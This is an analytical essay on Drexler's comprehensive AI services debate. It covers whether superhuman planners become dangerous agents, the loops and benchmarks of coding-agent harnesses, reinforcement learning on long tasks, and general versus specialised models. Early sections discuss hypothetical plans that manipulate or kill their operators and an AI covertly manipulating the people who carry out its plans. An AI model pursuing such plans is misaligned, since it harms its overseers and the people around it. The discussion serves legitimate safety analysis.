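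Richard Ngo replied to the conversation by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, where programs search through moves without trying to acquire anything. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. This leaves open why curing cancer should count as dangerous. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo agreed that this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Nobody in the discussion had a good answer. The question matters a great deal for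 Shah's safeguard, because the plans people most want from a superhuman planner are ones they could not have thought of themselves.

Shah's case is weaker if nobody checks the plan, though the builder might still have asked for something modest, and the plan maker might still interpret requests sensibly. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep strategic choices for themselves, but that prediction is about governments and large organisations and has little bearing on one person with an internet connection.

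### A planner for situations that do not exist

Ngo discussed many of the same points with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, in a long written conversation in September 2021. The transcript was later published. Nate Soares, who shares many of Yudkowsky's views, moderated.

Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky did not see how writing them down would help. He said that if a superintelligence designs tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences directly to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

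Ngo then proposed a purer example, a planner that can take any situation and goal and return a plan for reaching the goal, and that is given a situation nobody is actually in. It has to reason about consequences to produce a plan, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. Ngo thought it differed from a system that chooses its own outputs to achieve its goals. He later described a full consequentialist as having problem-solving skills and also using them to choose actions that achieve its goals. The hypothetical planner has those skills but doesn't use them to pursue goals of its own.

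Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner was coherent and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. An output that would kill its operators in the imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. Anyone could also describe the real world to it as the next hypothetical, which would make it the dangerous system people had feared without changing anything inside it.

Soares pointed out that some readers would still see a difference, because the planner only describes plans and the feared system carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said the planner was just "one line of outer shell command away" from the feared system. A shell command is a line of text that tells a computer to run a program, and it can pass one program's output to another as input. This is the same point as Dai's, except that Yudkowsky also estimated how little work the change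 would take.

Ngo answered that planners and agents can be very similar but are sometimes quite different. If developers train a system to give only a short, high-level description of a plan, the description may have little room for anything that works against the people who carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that he could already build a safe system of that kind, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He thought the danger depends on how hard the system had to work to find the plan. If people could save the world by following a short plan, someone would have to explain why they hadn't already thought of it.

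Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky thought 1% was far too much for a system that designs molecular machines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished a thought about killing its operators. Ngo was thinking of less powerful systems, just capable enough to do research that people cannot. He pointed out that AI already beat people at quite a few tasks without being able to even try to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed.

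Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about how dangerous the planner is before anyone connects it to anything. They hardly disagree about the work of connecting it, since Ngo never argued that this step would be difficult. But the "one line" is what must be added to a finished planner, and a good planner might be enormously hard to make. "One line" is also a figure of speech, and people have since measured how much software real agents need. Yudkowsky even suspected that a harmless planner would be the harder kind to get, because it would need a special internal structure, and ordinary training might instead produce a system that cares about more than hypothetical situations. If he is right, the extra work goes into keeping a planner bounded, which is nearly the reverse of Drexler's view.

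Soares summed up Yudkowsky's position with the heading "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition." Two years earlier, Shah had also located the instrumental goals in the plan, but drew the more hopeful conclusion that people can read them there and strike them out. Soares was thinking of plans that work whatever happens. His example is a plan for a start-up that succeeds nearly every time because it includes general methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points and putting pressure on them. Such a plan has to correct for obstacles, including people who try to stop it. So a reader can't always strike out the dangerous part, because it may be the same part that makes the plan work.

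### Unopposed preparation

Dai's original complaint was about section 32 of the report, where Drexler argues that superintelligent agents with bad goals need not threaten the world. In his argument, powerful services can come before agents, and people can use the services to strengthen defences. With nobody opposing the preparation, the defences can become strong enough to hold back dangerous agents.

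He has large defences in mind. Services that design attacks would compete against services that design protection, in simulations deliberately set up to favour the attackers. People would then deploy the winning systems with ample resources, monitor what any untrustworthy group could physically do, and intervene where necessary. He allows that civilisation might devote "literally astronomical" resources to this. Even with superhuman help, this would presumably take some time.

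The preparation can stay unopposed only if

*T*(first dangerous agent) − *T*(powerful services) ≥ time needed to prepare

Drexler argues that services can come first, or that they "will (or readily could)". This makes the left-hand side positive but doesn't establish its size. If preparing takes five years and connecting a plan maker to an executor takes a month, the defenders finish almost five years late. Dai concluded that the whole argument seemed to fail, or else needed an interpretation that made it irrelevant to strategy.

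Several of Drexler's remarks support Dai. In section 12.10 he says that services would lower the barriers to building AGI, because a system that can produce AI at a superintelligent level can presumably produce an agent too. In section 14.4 he says that people could use such services to build the general, autonomous, self-modifying systems that safety researchers worry about. Comprehensive services also include, by definition, the service of building unaligned agents. Drexler therefore can't claim that agents will stay hard to build for long after the services exist, and he doesn't really claim this.

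One way to save the argument is to say that the agent would not be powerful enough to need special defences. In section 31 Drexler explains that a great ability gives an agent strategic dominance only if others lack it, and an agent made from services that everyone can use has no monopoly on them. Shah suspected that this was Drexler's basic view. Dai objected that section 32 would then be unnecessary, since whatever protects the world from people armed with powerful services would also protect it from agents. Shah's explanation was that the early chapters contain Drexler's core model and the later ones answer particular objections, including Shah's own objection that an agent trained as a whole would outperform services. This makes sense of the report, but it means that section 32 addresses readers who expect agents to be stronger than services, and those readers most need a reason to believe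 in the delay.

Another way is to restrict access to the planners. The participant who defended Drexler over the cancer example thought Drexler expected senior decision makers to have powerful planning services and to limit who else could use them. That would work if responsible organisations had such services well before everyone else. The participant thought this plausible, but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

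Shah suggested in defence that long-range planning might be the last breakthrough. Unlike the other two defences, this one would attribute the delay to technical difficulty, so nobody would have to hold back. He offered two possible sources for his intuition that the problem was especially hard. Machine learning seemed very good at learning tasks and very bad at explicit reasoning, though this described the systems of 2019 better than it describes today's. People also like to build things from parts they understand, and nobody knew how to build a very long-range planner that way. The only concrete route he could see was to use reinforcement learning to train a system in an environment so complex that only long-range planners did well in it. Dai found it plausible that strategic planning would be one of the last services to arrive, but noted that Drexler does not make this argument.

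Ngo and Yudkowsky touched on the same question two years later. Ngo imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that time but lose track of its task after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky recalled a language model whose developers trained it on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (pieces of words) and then found that it could handle about 4,000. He would not have been surprised if it could handle ten times more than that. If a system trained on tasks of a few days generalised that well, it could handle tasks lasting months without a breakthrough in long-range planning.

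Even if planning does come last, Drexler's preparation has a problem, because much of it is long-range planning. The defenders would have to work out how a superintelligent attacker might behave over many years and design defences that will still hold at the end, which is about as demanding as planning could be. Before long-range planners exist, they would have to do this with weaker tools. Once long-range planners exist, the defenders can do it properly, but by then Dai's builder can connect one to an executor.

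## How much work it takes to turn a model into an agent

Dai and Yudkowsky were guessing how hard it would be to connect a planner that nobody had built. Programmers have since connected many language models to tools that act on the world, so anyone can now count the lines of code this took and check how well the resulting agents work.

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The rest of an agent is its harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

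### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a calendar program that rejects 29 February. The harness combines the request with general instructions and a description of the available tools, then sends the resulting text to the model. The model replies with a short plan (find the code that checks dates, correct it, run the tests) and a first command to search the program's files for "February".

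The model can't run this command itself, so the harness picks it out of the reply, runs it, and adds the command and its output to the end of the text. Then the harness sends the whole text back to the model, which reads the search results and writes the next command. When the tests pass, the model writes an agreed phrase that means it has finished, and the harness stops. The harness also stops if the model reaches a limit on steps or money.

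Let *h*ₜ be the whole text at step *t*, M the model, and R the part of the harness that runs commands. Then

*a*ₜ = M(*h*ₜ)

*o*ₜ = R(*a*ₜ)

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *o*ₜ

where *a* is the model's reply and *o* is the output. The same model makes the plan and chooses each action, and the harness does the clerical work in between. The plan is just a few lines of *h*, which the model can revise at any step, so Shah's reviewer would not necessarily have a finished plan to approve.

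The agent's memory is the growing text. This is crude and uses a lot of computing. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 50,000 at the fiftieth, for a total of about 1.3 million.

### AutoGPT

OpenAI opened its model GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, and within weeks someone had connected it to a command line and tried to get it to work on its own.

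AutoGPT made the idea famous in the spring of 2023. The user entered a few goals, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly, each time asking for reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. AutoGPT was easy to build but often failed on long tasks, either repeating the same search or listing more subtasks without producing a result.

Errors add up quickly in a loop like this. If any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. This calculation underestimates an agent that can notice and undo its mistakes, but the models of 2023 weren't good at that either.

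AutoGPT's failure alone does little to settle the disagreement between Drexler and Dai. It may have failed because its harness was too simple, which would mean integration was hard. Or its model may have been too weak, in which case an equally simple harness should start to work with a better model.

### A hundred lines of Python

Developers first tried better harnesses. In 2024 a team from Princeton and Stanford built SWE-agent, a coding agent with special tools and interfaces for the model. In July 2025 the same team released mini-SWE-agent, whose central part is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model a single tool, the standard bash command line. Each command runs independently of the last, and the harness adds every command and its output to the end of the text, as in the loop above.

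They tested the small harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether it has fixed the problem. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the small harness solved 65%, compared with the 70% Anthropic had reported for the same model in the company's own harness. The SWE-agent developers, who had spent more than a year on the larger program, wrote that they were "pretty stunned". They explained that earlier models were good at little besides chatting and needed complicated harnesses to do useful work, whereas companies now train models specifically to code as agents.

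Scores kept rising while the harness stayed much the same. The results table *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, shows that with the mini-SWE-agent harness, GPT-5 solves 69.0% of the problems, GPT-5.5 solves 82.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol solves 96.2%. Claude Opus 5 is first with 97.0%, using about 1.1 million tokens and just under ten minutes per problem. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark because they have so little left to solve.

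"A hundred lines" slightly understates the work, because it leaves out the scripts that start the program, the library that connects it to different models, and bash, which other people spent decades developing. But Dai was describing someone who connects existing services, and bash is a service that every programmer has. The builder also doesn't need a company's permission to use a good model. imec's *Does your harness* reports that Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, solved 86.0% in the same harness and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor.

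The benchmark is easier than these scores suggest. A person would need less than an hour each for 455 of the 500 problems and more than four hours for only three. The problems are also public, so some models may have been trained on the solutions.

### Changing the harness and keeping the model

If the harness did much of the work, a commercial one should beat a hundred lines of Python. Claude Code and Codex are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and Factory is another company's. Vals AI ran some models in these as well:

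| Model | Harness | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

The small harness solved more problems in both cases, but it also spent more, and the others might have caught up on an equal budget. Changing the harness moved the score by only three to six percentage points, whereas scores with mini-SWE-agent ranged from 7.8% for the weakest model in the table to 97.0% for the strongest.

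METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar comparison on longer tasks. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes four harnesses. ReAct is the plain loop. Triframe is more elaborate. Before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is another simple loop with a better file editor, and Claude Code can start extra copies of the model to search or plan.

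METR randomly resampled its results many times to see how often each harness would come out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither looked better. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex looked slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the commercial products, because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex would end a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

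*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues the opposite, that much of the recent gain in real-world ability came from harnesses like Claude Code and Codex and not from better models. It also criticizes METR for never testing models in these harnesses, but someone from METR replied in the comments that it had. The broader argument may still be right about people's experience at work, because a harness that asks sensible questions and shows its changes clearly can make a model far more useful to a programmer without raising its score on tasks it does alone. That kind of improvement matters less to the hurried builder Dai had in mind, who wants an agent that works alone.

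### One model to plan and another to act

In all these harnesses except Triframe, a single model can do everything. Other researchers have built systems closer to Shah's pair. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) starts from the idea that one model has trouble keeping track of a strategy while also choosing every click on a web page. Given the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", its planner returns two steps: open the list of contributors, then find and follow the top one. A separate executor turns each step into actions on the page.

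*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) rebuilt this design as a baseline in which the connection consists largely of written instructions. The planner receives the request, its earlier plans, the actions so far and the current page, then writes a plan in ordinary language, including what the executor should do if the page looks different than expected.

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all 16 planner-executor pairings of four models on five benchmarks. Every pair ran in the same harness, so a new pair needed no new integration work. To judge whether a mixed pair was worthwhile, the paper compared it with dividing the tasks between the two models at the same total cost, with each model carrying out its own plans. For example, if one model alone scores 50% at $1 per task and the other scores 70% at $3, a mixed pair that costs $2 per task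 has to beat 60%.

On software problems, GPT-5.4 as planner with the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above this baseline. The same two models with their roles reversed scored 8.1 points below it, and Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points below. On questions about financial documents, no pairing made much difference. Connecting two models therefore takes little work, but a good planner and a good executor won't necessarily work well together.

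*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that the handoff from planner to executor is itself an important source of failure, and that plans with several levels are particularly hard for a simple executor to follow. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), weaker models lost accuracy when they had to write plans in a fixed format, mostly because of formatting errors rather than bad reasoning. The strongest models scored about the same with or without a separate planning step, but the step multiplied their overhead, by up to 15 times for Claude Opus 5. Those tests used short mathematics and common-sense questions, which benefit little from a plan.

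*Who Plans, Who Edits?* (2026) tested a harder job, repairing the layout of analog circuits. Pairs in which a strong model planned and a cheap one executed succeeded in 26 of 34 runs. When the same models swapped roles, they succeeded in 9 of 22, so planning seems to be the part that needs a capable model. But every strong model working alone fixed the circuit every time. Pairing could still save money, since OpenAI's Astra itself used 39% as many tokens when it only planned as when it did the whole job. With Anthropic's models this saving disappeared, because the cheap executor wrote long replies and often failed.

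These results support Dai's view of how much wiring an agent needs, but they suggest that his design is unnecessary. Someone who wants a reliable agent and doesn't mind the price can use one strong model without a separate planner.

### Where the ability to finish long tasks came from

The loop in mini-SWE-agent is simpler than AutoGPT's, so the improvement must have come mostly from the models. Much of it probably came from reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps.

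For this, a developer needs a task with an automatic check, such as a program with a bug and a set of tests. The model attempts the task many times in a harness, and each attempt is a whole series of commands. The training software then makes the commands from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely. In a simple version, each attempt changes the model's weights in proportion to

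(*r* − *b*) × Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Here *r* is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, *b* is the average *r* for the task, and π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) is the probability the model gave its reply at step *t*. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, *b* is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25.

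Every command in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones. But habits that AutoGPT needed, such as rerunning the tests or backing out of a bad idea, appear more often in successes than in failures, so they become more common over many attempts. Because the final result alone determines the credit for every step, the model also learns planning and acting together, which is called end-to-end training.

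The evidence that this training caused the improvement is good but circumstantial. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of ability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. The report notes that tasks with checkable answers suit such training, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, also credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. But better training on ordinary text would also reduce errors at each step, and none of these measurements separates the two causes.

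METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the result. To calculate one, METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a human expert needs for a task and *H* is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

which is one half when *t* = *H*. The number β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

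GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. She warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally because the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

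In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. In February, *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown.

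The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but an error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

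Everyday work is harder than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An agent that finishes a week-long benchmark task may therefore be reliable only on everyday tasks that take about an hour.

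Even so, the growth is some evidence against Shah's suggestion that long-range planning might need a late breakthrough of its own. Agents went from tasks of a couple of hours to tasks of a work week in little over a year, and developers seem to have done it with more and better training of a familiar kind. But a week is far shorter than the thirty-year plans that worried Dai, so Shah could still be right about those.

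### Whose cost is it?

A defender of Drexler could reply that developers still have to do the hard part of integration, but now do it during training. This seems correct, because the same hundred lines of code make a poor agent with one model and an excellent one with another, depending on what the model has learned. Shah distinguished Drexler's agent from a connected pair partly by whether somebody had trained it as a whole. By that standard, today's coding agents are somewhat closer to the unitary agent, although their developers trained them on tasks that end.

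A system that receives a bug report, fixes the bug and stops is a service by Drexler's own definition, and it needs this training as much as an agent does, so the need for training doesn't support his argument. Companies pay for the training because customers want bugs fixed. Someone who wants an agent with a much larger goal can then start from the same model and harness. Dai was asking about the extra cost to that person, which so far looks very small.

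Changing an agent's request from "fix this bug" to "keep this account growing" takes one sentence, but making it good at the second job could take much more work, because reinforcement learning depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. If the result takes a year to appear, a developer who runs a thousand attempts in parallel will still wait a year before first adjusting the model. Some goals have no clear measure of success. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A service that advises governments on strategy would face the same difficulty, since nobody can check its advice quickly either.

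## One general model or many specialised ones

Claude Code and Codex run on general models, which can also translate a contract or explain a blood test. In 2019, Drexler instead expected broad ability to come from coordinating many narrower systems. Shah thought integrated systems would eventually outperform them.

### Two curves that cross

Shah's claim is about one task at a time. A developer can build a structured system from parts that people have designed or trained separately, or can train the whole system end to end. In 2019 Shah pointed out that end-to-end training had already won in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be winning in robotics. About two years later he stated the claim more carefully, saying that for any task, an end-to-end system with enough data, model size and computing power does better than a structured one on cases like those in its training.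 With less than that, the structured system usually does better, and harder tasks require more before the end-to-end system pulls ahead.

Let *r* stand for the three resources together and *d* for the difficulty of the task. The end-to-end score E and the structured score S are then two curves that cross at some point *c*(*d*):

E(*r*, *d*) > S(*r*, *d*) whenever *r* > *c*(*d*)

where *c*(*d*) rises with *d*.

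In a made-up example, *x* is the number of tenfold increases in resources from some starting point. On an easy task, the structured system scores 50 + 5*x* and the end-to-end system scores 20 + 15*x*, so they are equal at *x* = 3. On a harder task, the scores are 30 + 5*x* and 5 + 10*x*, which are equal at *x* = 5. A developer at *x* = 4 would therefore do better with the end-to-end system on the easy task (80 against 70) and the structured system on the hard one (50 against 45). With more resources, end-to-end systems take over the hard task too, and people use structured systems to attempt something harder still. Shah expected this pattern to continue until AI reached human level and a little beyond.

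No single result could refute the claim that such a level exists, because whenever an end-to-end system loses, its defenders can say it needed more data. But the order of events is testable. If the claim is true, structured systems should be the first to do each hard task, and end-to-end systems should replace them later.

Even if Shah is right about every task, the best system for each task might still be a service. A network trained end to end to translate speech is as bounded as a chain of three programs that does the same job. Shah found it reasonable to expect integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks. He also agreed that structured systems would cope better with cases unlike those in their training.

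### A system with many ends

Drexler asked what it could mean to train a truly general system end to end. Such training needs inputs, outputs and a score for the final result. These are obvious for a speech translator, but he could not see what single choice of them would train every skill efficiently and well in a system that chats, drives and does AI research. Researchers at the time were struggling to transfer learning even from one video game to similar ones.

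He also argues that focused parts, reused in many systems, will handle rare events better. A model trained only on roads may learn little about children chasing balls, who are rare on roads but common on playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour could give the driving system that knowledge. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics might do better to consult a mathematical system than to rediscover the mathematics.

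Drexler also argued from human organisations. Different people learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel because each subject has little bearing on the others, and he expected diminishing returns from any single system that tried to cover everything. Shah attributed this specialisation to the limits of human minds, and he seems to have the stronger argument on this point. A chemist needs years to retrain as an accountant, but thousands of chips can train one network on both subjects at once, and anyone who has the weights can copy the result.

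One of Drexler's own examples shows that specialisation doesn't require separate systems. Google researchers had built a translation network with thousands of small "experts" and a manager that chose several of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. Drexler takes this as evidence that even a seemingly indivisible task has parts. The example does support that claim, but a single training run found the parts. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) would call such a network one model if its manager and experts are trained together, and a system of several models if they are trained separately and then connected.

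Developers of large language models have since found an answer to Drexler's question about the score. They first train a model to predict the next token of text. Because the text covers subjects as different as chemistry, accounting and ball games, one score trains many skills at once, though not equally well, and developers can improve particular skills afterwards. The playground example now counts against Drexler's argument, because a driving system that starts from a general model already has some information about how children tend to follow a ball into the road.

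Learning one skill may still help little with a very different one. A participant in the 2019 discussion proposed testing this by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, then seeing how strong the connections become in training. Weak connections would support Drexler, but they wouldn't show that a single network can't hold both skills. Whether combining them is worthwhile depends largely on the cost.

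### Barnett's sum

In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's report had left out general models. The report had given him the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. Training from scratch made sense on the small budgets of 2018, but it is extremely wasteful if a good enough model takes 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

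Barnett imagined that it costs $1 trillion to train a separate model for any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Alternatively, a company could spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion on adapting it to each task. With more tasks, the totals are:

| Number of tasks | Separate models | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
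| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

A general model also changes when tasks are automated. After the first trillion dollars, each method has automated one task. With the general model, a further $99 billion pays for 99 more tasks, but with separate training it covers only about a tenth of the cost of one more. Barnett therefore expected many tasks to be automated at close to the same time, rather than gradually over several decades. He thought it debatable how sudden this would be, since each model is only somewhat more general than the last.

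If a general model costs *G*, adapting it costs *a* per task and a separate model costs *c*, the general model is cheaper when the number of tasks exceeds

*G* / (*c* − *a*)

With Barnett's figures, the general model breaks even at exactly one task, because he assumed that a model for one task costs as much as a model for everything. If a model for one task cost $11 billion, the general model would need to cover about 100 tasks to break even.

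Drexler makes a version of this objection in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and developers get the best results when they increase both in proportion. Compute therefore grows with the square of the model's size, so a model a tenth as large needs a hundredth as much. By this reckoning, the compute used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The small models would also need much less compute to run.

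The arithmetic is right, but it overstates the advantage of small models. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or a trillion tokens for a model with 50 billion parameters. There aren't a trillion tokens of text about cardiology, so a cardiology model would have to train mostly on general text, and the other 99 models would train on much of the same text again. Drexler also leaves out the time experts must spend choosing the data and checking the results, which he admits has held specialisation back. He grants that training one model on everything "has proved unexpectedly powerful". For cardiologists, he suggests starting by adapting an existing general model, which is what Barnett had in mind.

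Barnett and Drexler agree on a good deal. Barnett expects companies to shrink their adapted models, since general ones are expensive to run, and thinks a translator can lose much more of its generality than an artificial chief executive could. Drexler proposed in 2019 that developers who need a new service retrain the nearest existing one, though he didn't foresee that a single model would be a close starting point for almost every service.

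The $999 billion in Barnett's sum pays for abilities that an agent can use as well as any service can. If the services depend on a shared general model, the builder of an agent does not have to pay for those abilities again.

### What Drexler conceded and what he kept

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas with language models a single technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. In section 13 he had argued that an agent looks simple only because its complexity is hidden. He now thought language models suggested how one system could have broad abilities, "significantly (but not decisively) undercutting this argument". He added that general agents might be more directly accessible than people had thought. But he still considered a powerful unitary agent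 harder to develop than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

"Not decisively" is fair, because a general model can have all the abilities and still lack autonomy and long-term goals. However, there is very little in section 13 about why those would be difficult to add. Most of it is about the work of combining many functions, which language models have made much easier.

Drexler sounded more confident in January 2026, when he wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that compound systems with several components "have become dominant". His footnote cites a February 2024 post by Berkeley researchers. Their examples included AlphaCode 2, which used language models to generate up to a million candidate programs and then filtered them, and AlphaGeometry, which paired a language model with a conventional symbolic-reasoning program. They reported that 60% of companies' language-model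 applications retrieved outside documents in some form, and that 30% used chains of several steps.

AI can change a lot in two years, and "compound" is a broad term. Schiestle and Imbrie count a system as compound if it combines at least one AI model with a component that was not trained, and even rewriting a user's question before passing it to the model is enough. The hundred-line coding agent also qualifies, since it consists of a model, a short program and a command line. Compound systems surely dominate in this sense, but one general model may still supply nearly all of the learned ability. Drexler's 2019 picture depends on the stronger claim that several specialised models together do better than one general model.

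### The olympiad and the game of Go

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, has six problems worth a total of 42 points. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the problems with two specialised systems, AlphaProof for formal proofs and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the two systems together earned 28 points, a silver-medal score.

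A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. The olympiad's president, quoted in The Independent, confirmed that Google DeepMind earned 35 points, enough for gold. According to the South China Morning Post, both companies used general-purpose reasoning models that worked in ordinary language, unlike earlier attempts. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who credited general methods and not "narrow, task-specific methodology". OpenAI's model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, and it had no tools.

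In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote got a perfect score on the maths Olympiad problems, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students did the same, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The same article describes an informal test by an investor in which four other systems also scored the full 42 points. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, which make general models, and one came from Axiom Math, a start-up that works on mathematics.

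Events in 2024 and 2025 fit Shah's order well. A structured system did the hard task first, and an integrated one then overtook it. The seven extra points don't cleanly measure the difference between the two approaches, though, because the general models were a year newer and the problems had changed. By 2026, olympiad results could no longer separate the approaches. Still, AlphaGeometry was one of the Berkeley researchers' examples, and general models had passed its successor about six months before Drexler wrote that compound systems were dominant.

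Schiestle and Imbrie describe an earlier case of the same kind. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did both with a single network and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. It surpassed the earlier versions after three days of training and used 4 specialised chips, while AlphaGo had trained for several months and used 48. AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely by playing against itself, without records of human games, so merging the networks was only part of the reason for its improvement.

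Something similar happened with reasoning. Users found that language models did better on hard questions when prompted to work step by step, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to work this way. Schiestle and Imbrie also describe the reverse, in which a new model leads people to build new systems around it. If both processes continue, the most advanced work at any given time may often come from a system with several parts, even as developers keep training single models to do what those parts do. Shah's prediction and Drexler's 2026 statement could therefore both be true.

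### Driving software and routers

For object detection in a self-driving car, engineers can train separate networks for the cameras and the radar and then combine their predictions, or train one network on all the signals.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a cyclist ahead, and at dusk either the camera's signal or the radar's signal alone would raise it to 40%. If a separate network handles each sensor and reports only what it considers more likely than not, neither reports a cyclist. Each signal multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 6, so if the sensors err independently, the combined odds are 36 to 9, or an 80% chance, and a single network that receives both signals can learn to brake.

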